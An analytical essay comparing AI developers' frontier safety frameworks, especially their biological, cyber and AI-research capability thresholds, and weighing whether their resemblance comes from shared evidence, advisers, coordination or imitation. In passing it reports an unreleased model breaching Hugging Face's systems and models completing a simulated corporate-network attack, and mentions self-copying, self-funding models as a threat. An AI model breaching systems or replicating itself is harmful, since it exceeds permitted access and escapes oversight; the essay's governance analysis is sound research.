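# Why AI developers' frontier safety thresholds resemble one another: shared evidence, coordination or imitation

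## Safety frameworks, capability thresholds and the Seoul commitments

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and decide what safeguards they need. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and at least eleven other developers in North America, Asia and the Middle East have since published their own. Many of these frameworks single out the same few dangers, usually biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI that speeds up AI research, and many use similar terms to describe the point at which a danger becomes serious.

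### How a framework works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of ability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It defines two levels in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic technical background in the subject) who wants to create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models for this ability and has promised not to release a model that has it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. It has also promised to keep such a model suitably secure during development. At Critical, safeguards against the risk are also required during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model.

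No single test settles whether a model has reached such a level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a research non-profit's comparison of twelve frameworks, describes some of the methods. Biologists help to write questions, and testers compare the model's long answers with those of experts. When Anthropic assessed Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it also ran trials to see how much the model helped novices, and checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. Someone must then judge whether the combined results show that a model has reached the level. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a non-profit and a panel of experts grade AI companies on safety, notes that OpenAI's framework does not clearly map its levels to particular tests or scores.

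The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls arrangements of this kind "if-then commitments", because the developer takes a certain step if a model can do a certain thing. Where a developer sets its thresholds can therefore affect what it builds and when. In 2025 several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that further testing would show that a model had crossed a threshold. In August 2026 OpenAI said that Astra, a system it was about to release, might have reached a critical threshold for cybersecurity, and that another unreleased model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was by then rewriting its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training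 by trial and reward) while it strengthened safeguards, as eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported.

A capability threshold describes a level of model ability that, once reached, requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds Critical Capability Levels, and Amazon calls them Critical Capability Thresholds. OpenAI's High level in biology is an example of a common type, the non-expert threshold, which a model reaches when it can significantly help people with little training create a biological threat.

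Much of the language in these thresholds concerns uplift, the extra ability a person gains from using a model compared with what they could do without it. A student who could have found the same laboratory protocol through a search engine has gained nothing. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline as much as on the model, and developers choose different baselines. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Both baselines are strict, because one that included last year's chatbots would make almost any new model look less dangerous.

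Developers also need a rule for when to test again. One measure they can use is effective compute, the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a better training method gets the same performance from half the computation, a developer that uses as much computation as before has twice the effective compute. A rule based on effective compute can then require new tests even though the raw figure has not changed. Lawmakers have tended to use the raw figure. The European Union's AI Act applies its safety duties to models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. California's law on frontier AI, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), sets its threshold at 10²⁶, and most of its requirements apply only to companies that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

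Third-party evaluators are outside bodies that test a developer's models or advise on its framework. One of them, METR, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models and studies their risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association whose members include those five developers and Microsoft. Member firms have agreed to use it to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and worrying capabilities. These organisations have ties to several developers, which is one reason not to assume that the developers reached their thresholds separately.

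### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of such a policy in 2023, and Anthropic published version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI came next with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, dated 18 December 2023, which it described as a living document (OpenAI, 2023). Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

Four days later, Britain and South Korea opened the AI Seoul Summit as co-hosts and announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments). Companies without a safety framework promised to publish one, with thresholds for intolerable risk, before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Amazon, Microsoft, Samsung, Zhipu.ai of China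 and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates among the sixteen.

Anthropic and OpenAI published their frameworks months before Seoul, so the commitments cannot explain what those two frameworks have in common. Google DeepMind published four days before signing, when it presumably knew what the commitments would say, so they could have influenced its framework. Every developer that published after Seoul could read all three frameworks first.

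METR's first comparison, in August 2024, covered only three policies. Magic, a small company that builds coding models, and Naver, the South Korean internet company, published theirs that summer. Most of the others waited for the deadline. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI (the last with a draft) all published in the first half of February 2025, within days of the Paris summit. Imitation seems most likely among frameworks like these, written to the same deadline with the same earlier frameworks available as models. But the deadline explains only why they appeared together, so their similarity needs another explanation.

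### How many frameworks there are

Sixteen organisations originally signed the Seoul commitments, and 01.AI, MiniMax, NVIDIA and Magic joined after the summit, bringing the total to twenty. The official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), carries a note of 7 February 2025 about additions to the list. In December 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, all from signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the documents, also lists the other eight signatories. Six of them had published no such framework. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks.

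| What the signatory had published | Signatories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework with capability thresholds | Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | 9 |
| Safety framework without capability thresholds | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA | 3 |
| Another kind of document | IBM, Samsung | 2 |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 6 |

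The split between the first two rows follows METR's reading. Only nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds in METR's sense. The other three include those of Cohere and NVIDIA, which give much of their attention to risks in particular fields of use as well as to catastrophes. It is therefore wrong to claim that all twelve developers agree on where the thresholds belong.

The table omits some important developers. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed the Seoul commitments and have published no framework, although both have signed safety commitments from a Chinese state research institute. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) says that all the frontier AI companies adopted the Seoul commitments, which is true only if "frontier" excludes those two.

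The Future of Life Institute checked nine large developers in June 2026 and found that two of the Seoul signatories that had lacked a framework, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai), still had none. Developers that had already published frameworks had added more documents, largely because of new law. SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework. In Europe, a Code of Practice sets out how companies can meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code's "safety and security frameworks" are the same sort of document under another name, according to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral have signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined. Because Mistral signed, it is harder to tell whether it has a framework, since a company can supply a document to the EU's AI Office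 that does not appear on any public list.

Anthropic was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with the Californian law, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It used a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and said that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy. OpenAI (2026) made the same division on 28 May, using a Frontier Governance Framework for the law in California and Europe and keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation. In April 2026 Meta published an Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which the Future of Life Institute lists beside Meta's older Frontier AI Framework. The documents also change often. By November 2026 METR's index held nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 1.0 to 3.4.

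Anterola and colleagues report that Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, because version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the category. That is correct for the policy, but Anthropic's compliance framework has two levels for cyber offence. Whether Anthropic agrees with OpenAI that cyberattacks need a threshold therefore depends on which document one reads. It is safest to count by developer and to give the date and name of the document used for each. The best full count on that basis is still METR's, which found that twelve developers had a framework in December 2025 and nine of them had capability thresholds.

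### Why the cause of the resemblance matters

A regulator who wants to know whether the non-expert threshold is in the right place has little direct evidence to go on. Anterola and colleagues tried to work out a numerical minimum standard for biological risk and concluded that there was too little evidence to support one. The general quality of the frameworks is not very reassuring either. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored all twelve and found that a company that adopted every leading practice of its peers would reach 54%, three times the score of the median framework. The regulator is left with the agreement itself, and if so many companies with so much expertise have settled on roughly the same threshold, perhaps it is about right.

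Agreement among developers is stronger evidence that their thresholds are right if they chose them independently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer working alone has a 30% chance of setting the threshold too high, so that safeguards arrive too late. The chance that nine independent developers would all make that mistake is about one in 50,000, but if one developer chose the threshold and the other eight copied it, the chance would still be 30%. A regulator who knew only that the nine thresholds agreed could not tell which had happened. The truth may well be somewhere in between, for example if the developers thought for themselves but relied on the same few studies and advisers.

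The question matters in practice because the thresholds are making their way into public rules. SB 53 requires large developers to describe their thresholds but lets them decide where to set them. Anterola and colleagues think the existing thresholds differ too much and have too little justification. They want common minimum standards that outsiders can audit, and they start from wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already published. A common standard would reflect three considered opinions if those companies reached similar wording separately. If two of them took the wording from the third, the standard would turn one company's early guess into a rule for the whole industry.

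## How to measure the similarity, and what it comes to

Two developers can worry about the same dangers, organise their frameworks under the same headings and still require safeguards for quite different models. It therefore helps to compare frameworks at five levels: the risk domains they cover, the structure of the document, the content of each threshold, the numbers it contains, and the tests that decide whether a model has crossed it. Developers agree most on domains and least on numbers and tests, even though the tests do more than the domains to determine when a developer has to act.

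The table below scores the twelve frameworks as they stood in December 2025. The domain score shows how many of the three most common dangers (biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research) a framework covers. The structure score shows how many of nine elements METR found in it. The last two columns give the main figures and pass marks that METR quotes, and a dash means it quotes none.

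| Developer | Domains (of 3) | Structure (of 9) | Non-expert biological threshold | Numbers | Pass mark on a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 3 | 8 | Yes | – | – |
| Anthropic | 3 | 9 | Yes | Retest at 4 times the effective compute, or after six months | – |
| Cohere | 0 | 4 | No | – | – |
| G42 | 2 | 9 | Yes | – | Scores below an outside model known to be under the threshold |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 9 | Yes | – | – |
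| Magic | 3 | 7 | Yes | Tenfold fall in the cost of a cyberattack | 50% on LiveCodeBench, a coding test |
| Meta | 2 | 9 | Yes | Software flaws that take experts a month to find | – |
| Microsoft | 3 | 9 | Yes | Retest every six months | – |
| Naver | 1 | 5 | No | Retest every three months, or at six times the performance | – |
| NVIDIA | 2 | 5 | No | – | – |
| OpenAI | 3 | 9 | Yes | A generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time | – |
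| xAI | 2 | 6 | No | – | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions |

### Domains and headings

Eleven of the twelve frameworks cover biological weapons, alone or as part of CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) weapons. Ten cover cyberattacks and six cover automated AI research. These totals come from METR's list of threat models, the ways each developer thinks a model could cause a catastrophe. A separate table in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the same three totals.

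The counts depend slightly on how the policies are classified, but no reasonable recount would change the order. Cohere lists malware among malicious uses, and including it would bring the cyber total to eleven. Microsoft includes AI research under "advanced autonomy", while Meta considers it only as a capability that might improve a model's other dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues also list a category for G42, covering autonomous operation and manipulation, that METR leaves out. Outside these three domains, the developers cover different risks. Google DeepMind covers harmful manipulation, NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination, and Magic covers models that copy themselves and fund themselves through cybercrime.

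A developer can cover a domain without setting a threshold in it. NVIDIA and Naver name biological weapons but have no capability threshold for them. xAI has a biological threshold in METR's sense, but it is based on how often the model answers questions it should refuse. A very capable model could therefore pass by refusing, while a weak one could fail by trying to answer. That leaves eight developers whose thresholds describe a level of biological capability.

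For cyberattacks, the number falls from ten to seven because xAI relies on its models' refusals, NVIDIA has no thresholds, and Anthropic has not set an exact one. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy described a worrying level of cyber ability but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) nonetheless lists this description among the industry's cyber thresholds, so relying on its table would give a count of eight.

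The structure of the documents looks more uniform. All twelve describe safeguards for deployed models, accountability arrangements and a way to update the policy. Eleven cover the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to run a copy. Nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and nine state when or how often the developer will test. Eight have conditions for halting development. Only seven commit the developer to drawing out a model's full abilities during testing. The twelve frameworks contain 89 of a possible 108 elements, or 82%, and six of them (Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) have all nine.

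The 82% figure overstates the similarity. METR's list comes from its 2024 comparison of three frameworks and includes only what they had in common, so the count leaves out anything peculiar to one developer. The same heading can also cover very different promises. METR finds conditions for halting development in Microsoft's framework, where the company promises to pause if it cannot sufficiently reduce a risk, and in NVIDIA's, which mentions "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". METR gives Google DeepMind the same credit for a passage on when it would consider a risk acceptable. That passage allows the company to accept weaker security than it recommends if it thinks the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

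*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* used 65 criteria instead of nine and reached a much less favorable assessment. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. METR found some form of accountability in every framework, but on these criteria seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having an executive in charge of risk was also zero. No developer reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. This is a serious gap, since a threshold is supposed to mark the point at which risk becomes intolerable.

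### The biological thresholds side by side

The case for convergence rests mainly on biology. The next table lists the eight thresholds for non-experts, again as of December 2025. The baselines for Amazon, Anthropic and Meta come from the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief that compares the thresholds of six member companies.

| Developer | Who receives help | How much help | What they can then do | Compared with |
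|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A "non-subject matter expert" | "Material uplift" | "Reliably produce and deploy" a CBRN weapon | Public research and tools |
| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly help" | Create or obtain CBRN weapons, and deploy them | Online resources of 2023 |
| G42 | Someone with "only introductory biology experience" | "Enabling" | Develop a biological weapon | Not stated |
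| Google DeepMind | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | Cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
| Magic | A "non-expert malicious actor" | "Expert-level guidance" | Synthesise "a viable pandemic agent" | Not stated |
| Meta | Small groups of low or moderate skill | "Significant uplift" (high) or "uniquely enable" (critical) | Carry out the complex laboratory work behind known, medium-impact weapons | Public research and tools |
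| Microsoft | A person with a science education (high) or a "low-skilled actor" (critical) | "Meaningful uplift" (high) or "significantly lowers the barriers" (critical) | Develop and deliver a known CBRN threat | Not stated |
| OpenAI | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools of 2021 |

The eight thresholds are clearly similar. All of them concern people who are not experts, although Google DeepMind defines these people by their resources and the other seven developers by their skill. Five developers use a word such as "significant", "meaningful" or "material" to say how much help is too much, and none of the five gives it a measurable meaning. Only Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI describe the threats as "known". But Anthropic, G42 and Magic deal with novel weapons in a separate threshold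 or clause, so they also seem to distinguish known threats from novel ones. Amazon and Google DeepMind don't make this distinction.

A model that enables a chemistry graduate to make a known biological agent, but is no use for releasing it, would reach some developers' thresholds and not others. On a literal reading, it would reach OpenAI's High level, which requires only that a novice can create the threat. It would not reach Amazon's or Anthropic's threshold, because both also require deployment, or Microsoft's, because the graduate cannot deliver the weapon. Whether it would reach Magic's depends on whether the agent could cause a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum summarises the common threshold as help to "obtain, produce, or deploy" biological threats, which obscures the disagreement over whether help with production alone is enough.

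The developers also disagree about who counts as a non-expert. Microsoft would call the chemistry graduate medium-skilled and reserves its critical level for help to people with less skill. A physics professor is a non-expert under Amazon's wording. Anthropic is unusually specific about circumstances, imagining attackers who have funding and up to a year but start with no specialised expertise.

The thresholds also differ in their baselines. If "existing tools" include freely available AI models, Amazon's baseline rises whenever someone releases a better one, while OpenAI's stays fixed at 2021. The Forum argues that a fixed year keeps the baseline from shifting but may prove too rigid as other risks change, and it leaves the choice open.

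Google DeepMind's threshold differs in kind. Anterola and colleagues distinguish capability thresholds, which depend on what a model can do, from outcome thresholds, which depend on the harm that is likely to follow. They write the expected harm from one type of attack as

N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm if it does. A capability threshold mostly concerns P, while an outcome threshold concerns the whole product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model raises a novice's chance of success from 1% to 5%. If somebody makes an attempt once in ten years, the model adds 0.004 successful attacks a year. If there are ten attempts a year, it adds 0.4. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so OpenAI should classify it in the same way, but Google DeepMind could reasonably reach two different answers. Google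 DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version of April that year, keeps this wording and adds a lower level for harm that is significant but not severe.

Two developers may agree that a model has crossed a threshold but respond differently. If a model reaches Meta's high level, Meta does not release it and works to reduce the risk to moderate, whereas OpenAI may release a High model with safeguards.

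Developers agree even less when the person receiving help is an expert. OpenAI's Critical level covers a model that helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that completes the engineering of a threat with no human help. Anthropic's upper threshold concerns state programmes with moderate resources and expert teams. Microsoft assigns the same high level to helping an expert create a new weapon as to helping a science graduate create a known one, and moves up to critical only if the new threat is "highly dangerous". Amazon and Google DeepMind have no separate threshold for experts. The Forum finds full consensus only on the importance of measuring help to low-skilled people.

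### Cyberattacks and AI research as contrast cases

The cyber column doesn't look like the biological one, which suggests that developers have not generally converged on thresholds. For OpenAI and Microsoft, the table gives the lower of two levels.

| Developer | Attacker | What the model must make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, about undergraduate level | Finding valuable new software flaws and automating attacks that use them |
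| G42 | Not stated | Automating powerful attacks on "unsecured or secured targets", with critical damage |
| Google DeepMind | Not stated | High-impact attacks that add expected harm at severe scale |
| Magic | An expert, or a talented student with three months and $1 million of computing | Cutting the expert's costs tenfold, or giving the student a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure |
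| Meta | Not stated | Automatically taking over a well-protected corporate network, exploiting critical flaws before defenders can fix them, or running scams on a large scale |
| Microsoft | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
| OpenAI | Not stated | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets", or automating the discovery and use of flaws |

The cyber thresholds have no common attacker equivalent to the non-expert. Four of the seven wordings mention no attacker, and the other three differ on how skilled the attacker is. The targets also vary. G42's wording includes unsecured systems, while Meta's first scenario assumes a fully patched network with the best current protection. A model could therefore do enough damage to badly defended companies to concern G42 well before it could do what Meta describes.

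Jackson and colleagues do see "growing convergence" here, but only in the elements that make up the thresholds. They identify six recurring elements, including the attacker's skill, attacks on infrastructure and zero-day flaws, which the software's maker doesn't yet know about. Zero-day flaws are the most common element but appear in only five developers' wordings, and complete automation of an attack appears in two. Jackson and colleagues also point out that developers that share an element interpret and apply it differently.

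For example, Anterola and colleagues compare how two models released in April 2026 performed on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts. OpenAI classified it as High for cybersecurity, added safeguards and launched a trusted access programme. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, but Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold. The policy therefore did not require precautions for cyber capabilities, though Anthropic may still have taken some.

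All six developers that cover automated AI research have set a threshold for it. They agree that the danger lies in AI taking over the work of its own developers, but disagree about how much of that work it must take over to reach the threshold. In Anthropic's December 2025 policy, the lower threshold was full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. OpenAI's High level is equivalent to giving every researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Google DeepMind has one level for a substantial acceleration of AI progress and another for a model that can replace any team of the company's capabilities researchers at about the same cost. Amazon's only threshold requires full automation of research, development and deployment. A model could plausibly pass Anthropic's lower threshold years before Amazon's, or perhaps only months before if progress is fast.

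### Numbers and tests

The eight biological thresholds contain no numbers apart from the baseline years. Other parts of the frameworks have a few, but developers seldom choose the same ones. Anthropic retests after a fourfold rise in effective compute, and Naver after a sixfold rise in performance, which it gauges by the amount of computing. The only figure in the first table that two developers share is six months, the interval at which both Anthropic and Microsoft account for improvements made after training. xAI defines a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. California's law has the same dollar figure, but its human toll is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured.

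Different numbers can express much the same idea. OpenAI's Critical level for AI research includes a model that produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains this for several months. Anthropic's policy of April 2026 refers to progress at double the expected rate. Three months at five times the normal speed yields 15 months of progress, 12 more than usual. A year at double speed yields 24 months of progress, also 12 more than usual. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the two as implying the same extra progress, provided that "several months" means three.

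But a model could cross one threshold without crossing the other. On an index that combines many tests, Anthropic's best score rose from 145 to 161 in the 134 days before Claude Mythos Preview appeared. That is about 44 points a year, roughly 2.7 times the rate of 16 in an earlier period. The increase exceeds Anthropic's factor of two but is far short of OpenAI's factor of five. This alone does not mean the model crossed Anthropic's threshold, which also requires that automation could plausibly explain much of the speed-up.

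The tests have even less in common. Anterola and colleagues list seven candidate measures for biology and identify only one that both OpenAI and Anthropic use, the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge. Anthropic alone runs the uplift trials on their list, and it treats a doubling of performance as a warning sign. OpenAI has its own test of laboratory troubleshooting. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" meant to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. These can draw on test results, expert assessments and other information, but the framework doesn't specify scores for them.

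Magic and xAI are the exceptions, because they publish pass marks. Magic's only triggers further testing. If a model scores above 50% on the coding test, the company must put a full set of dangerous-capability tests in place before going much further. G42 presumes that its own model is below a threshold if it does worse on public tests than an outside model that is definitely below it. Some of G42's agreement with other developers therefore results from its method.

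Elsewhere, much depends on judgement. In Anthropic's trial, Claude Opus 4 improved performance by a factor of 1.82, short of two, but Anthropic still applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. OpenAI did the same for GPT-5 in August, without definitive evidence that the model had reached its High threshold. In November, Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's biological threshold. Gemini may have been less dangerous, or Google DeepMind's threshold may be higher, or its tests may be less likely to show that a model has reached it. Although the companies' published thresholds are worded similarly, outsiders can't tell from the wording which of these is true.

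### Two verdicts on the same thresholds

The Frontier Model Forum concluded in May 2025 that biosafety thresholds are typically "slight variations on the same core" threshold. In July 2026 Anterola and colleagues wrote that companies' thresholds "differ substantially". Both are right because they describe different things. The Forum compared the content of one threshold in one domain across six of its members. Google DeepMind's wording was also closer to the rest at the time. It referred to "significantly" assisting "a low-resourced actor". Anterola and colleagues compared three companies across biology, cyberattacks and AI research, and they included the tests.

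Both sides have a stake in how similar the thresholds appear, which makes their concessions informative. The Forum was trying to establish a consensus among its members as well as report one, and Anterola and colleagues want a common standard, which is easier to justify if the existing thresholds are inconsistent. Yet the Forum admits that nobody has defined "significant" and that the right baseline is an open question. Anterola and colleagues accept that the lower biological thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind converge on the same general meaning, but call this convergence "only textual". That description also fits the other five developers in the biological table. The wordings are similar enough that a common influence is worth looking for, but too vague to show that the developers would stop at the same point.

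Much of the discussion of convergence starts from biology, where agreement is unusually strong. This invites a selection error, because looking only at eight similar biological thresholds makes a strong common cause, such as a shared document that everyone copied, seem more likely than it is. A cause that acted on whole frameworks should have made the other thresholds similar too. Yet the same developers, often in the same document and on the same day, wrote cyber thresholds that don't agree on the attacker and research thresholds that range from the work of one junior employee to the entire process of building AI. Any explanation of the biological thresholds therefore has to account for why the cyber and research thresholds differ much more, even though the companies had the same chances to copy, confer or read the same evidence.

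## The rival explanations and what each predicts

Anthropologists have long had difficulty explaining why separate groups have similar rules. Tylor's *On a Method of Investigating the Development of Institutions* (1889) tabulated the marriage customs of about 350 peoples and counted how often two customs occurred together. In 22 cases, peoples who named parents after their children also had husbands living with their wives' families. Chance might have produced 11 such cases. Tylor hoped to use these counts to infer the causes that act on all of humanity. The statistician Francis Galton objected that the societies might have taken their customs from a single model. *Methods for the analysis of policy interdependence* (Gilardi, 2012) explains that Tylor's many observations would then amount to just one.

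Researchers cannot count cases as independent if they have influenced one another, a difficulty social scientists call Galton's problem. The eight developers with a non-expert threshold may therefore amount to fewer than eight independent observations, depending on how each arrived at its threshold.

### Who influences whom

Independent arrival means that each developer considered the danger alone and reached the same answer because the answer is obvious. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, call this "spurious diffusion", because it looks as if a policy had spread from one adopter to the next. They point out that this explanation assumes the problem has a built-in rational solution, since otherwise many people would be unlikely to reach similar answers separately. The non-expert threshold may be such a solution. A virologist needs a chatbot's help less than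 a chemistry student does, and there are far more students than virologists, so anyone thinking about AI and biological weapons might well start with the student.

In the shared-evidence explanation, the same study or body of expert judgement informs each developer's view of the danger, and the developers still don't influence one another. If that evidence had pointed to a different conclusion, all the thresholds based on it would have been different too.

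In the shared-advisers explanation, the similarities come from a person or organisation that has worked with several developers, such as a third-party evaluator. Advisers pass on their opinions, favourite tests and turns of phrase as well as evidence. We can distinguish this explanation from shared evidence by asking whether different laboratory results or different advisers would have changed the thresholds.

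An imposed template also influences every developer from one source, but the source is a government or another body that developers cannot easily ignore. The template need not be a law. The Seoul commitments were voluntary, but a company that had publicly signed them would have found it awkward to publish nothing. METR's 2023 proposal for safety policies doesn't count as an imposed template, because a developer could ignore it without consequence.

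In the other two explanations, developers influence one another's thresholds. In coordination, they talk, directly or through a shared body, and settle on a common position in which each has some say. In imitation, the influence runs one way, and a later developer adopts a threshold because an earlier one has it. If the earlier developer had chosen a different threshold, the later one would have adopted that instead, but the later developer's views could not have changed the earlier one's choice.

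### Where these explanations come from

Three of the six explanations closely resemble ones from sociology. *The iron cage revisited* (DiMaggio and Powell 2000, first published in 1983) examines why organisations in the same field grow more alike even as the people who run them try to change them. It describes three kinds of pressure. Coercive pressure comes from governments and other bodies an organisation depends on, normative pressure comes from professions whose members share training and networks, and mimetic pressure leads organisations that are unsure what to do to copy others. These correspond roughly to an imposed template, shared advisers and imitation.

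Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* reports that Powell had noticed colourfully dressed students going into the bathrooms before job interviews and coming out in muted business clothes. An observer could not tell from the clothes alone whether the students had copied one another, followed a careers adviser or each guessed what employers like. Safety frameworks present the same puzzle, complicated by the fact that they are alike only in places. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, objects that research in DiMaggio and Powell's tradition has concentrated on growing similarity and overlooked divergence. Such research could miss the differences between developers' cyber thresholds, for example.

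Political scientists who study how policies spread between countries use a slightly different list. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, treat independent choice as the null hypothesis and propose four alternative mechanisms. Under coercion, a powerful country or lender changes the consequences of adopting a policy. Under competition, a government follows its rivals to avoid losing investment or exports. Under learning, other countries' experience changes a government's beliefs about what works. Under emulation, a government adopts what peers or respected experts consider proper, without being able to tell whether it works better.

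Coercion again corresponds to an imposed template. Competition and emulation both count as imitation here, since a developer that loosens a threshold to keep up with a rival is adopting the rival's threshold because the rival has it. Learning is harder to place. Governments can often see how a policy turned out. Gilardi describes research by Volden, who found that American states were more likely to copy a children's health insurance policy from a state that had succeeded in insuring more poor children. Biological thresholds have no such record. Developers can learn from experiments on models, but when a developer adopts a rival's threshold because it has "worked", that can mean little more than that nothing has gone wrong so far.

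None of the four mechanisms quite covers companies that set thresholds together, since Simmons and colleagues regard diffusion as characteristically uncoordinated. A broader 2005 scheme by Elkins and Simmons, summarised in *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*, divides clustered decisions into similar responses to similar conditions, coordinated action (which includes both cooperation and coercion), and diffusion. For safety thresholds it is better to separate cooperation from coercion, because companies that negotiate with one another contribute their own judgement, while companies that fill in a government's form may not.

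### Why the same decision can carry different information

Braun and Gilardi fit the mechanisms into one formula. They wrote it for governments, but it works for a developer that has threshold *i* and is considering its rivals' threshold *j*. Let *m* be how effective the developer believes its own threshold to be and *n* how effective it believes the rivals' to be, each on a scale from 0 to 1. *Uᵢ* and *Uⱼ* are the payoffs from having each threshold, *C* is the cost of trying to change, and *p* is the chance that the attempt succeeds. Keeping the old threshold is worth *mUᵢ*. Trying to change is worth *pnUⱼ* + (1 − *p*)*mUᵢ* − *C*. The developer therefore tries to change if

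*nUⱼ* − *mUᵢ* > *C*/*p*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's own threshold and its rivals' seem equally effective (0.6) and equally beneficial (10), that the burden of changing is 1, and that the attempt has an even chance of success. The left side is 0 and the right side is 2, so the developer keeps its threshold. It then reads a new study and concludes that the rivals' threshold is more effective, which raises *n* to 0.9. The left side becomes 9 − 6 = 3, so the developer changes. Another developer in the same starting position sees no study, but learns that regulators and journalists approve of the rivals' threshold, which raises *Uⱼ* to 15. Its left side is also 9 − 6 = 3, so it changes too.

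The two developers could publish identical thresholds, but only the decision based on the study is evidence of where the threshold should be.

A rise in *n* doesn't always come from evidence either. Braun and Gilardi include cases in which people come to take a policy for granted and so believe in it without checking. Their example is ISO 9000, a set of quality certificates for companies that has spread widely despite its doubtful effect on efficiency. The non-expert threshold could come to be taken for granted simply by appearing in enough frameworks.

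### What to expect of each explanation

Researchers who study policy diffusion often use statistics to separate these mechanisms, but eight thresholds are too few for that. Gilardi notes that tracing the process within individual cases reveals more about mechanisms anyway. The table lists what to look for. "Arbitrary details" are features a developer could have chosen differently without making the threshold better or worse.

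| Explanation | Timing | Shared arbitrary details | Acknowledgements | Members and non-members of a group | Response to new evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent arrival | Any order, as each developer starts to worry about its own models | None, except by chance | Reasons, but no sources | No difference | Each developer revises by itself |
| Shared evidence | After the study | Only those in the study | The study | No difference if the study is public | All who relied on the study revise, without waiting for one another |
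| Shared advisers | After the adviser starts work with each developer | The adviser's usual wording and tests | The adviser | The adviser's clients are more alike | Clients revise when the adviser's opinion changes |
| Coordination | After meetings, often close together | Those the participants settled on | The shared body, or nobody | Members are more alike | Members revise together or not at all |
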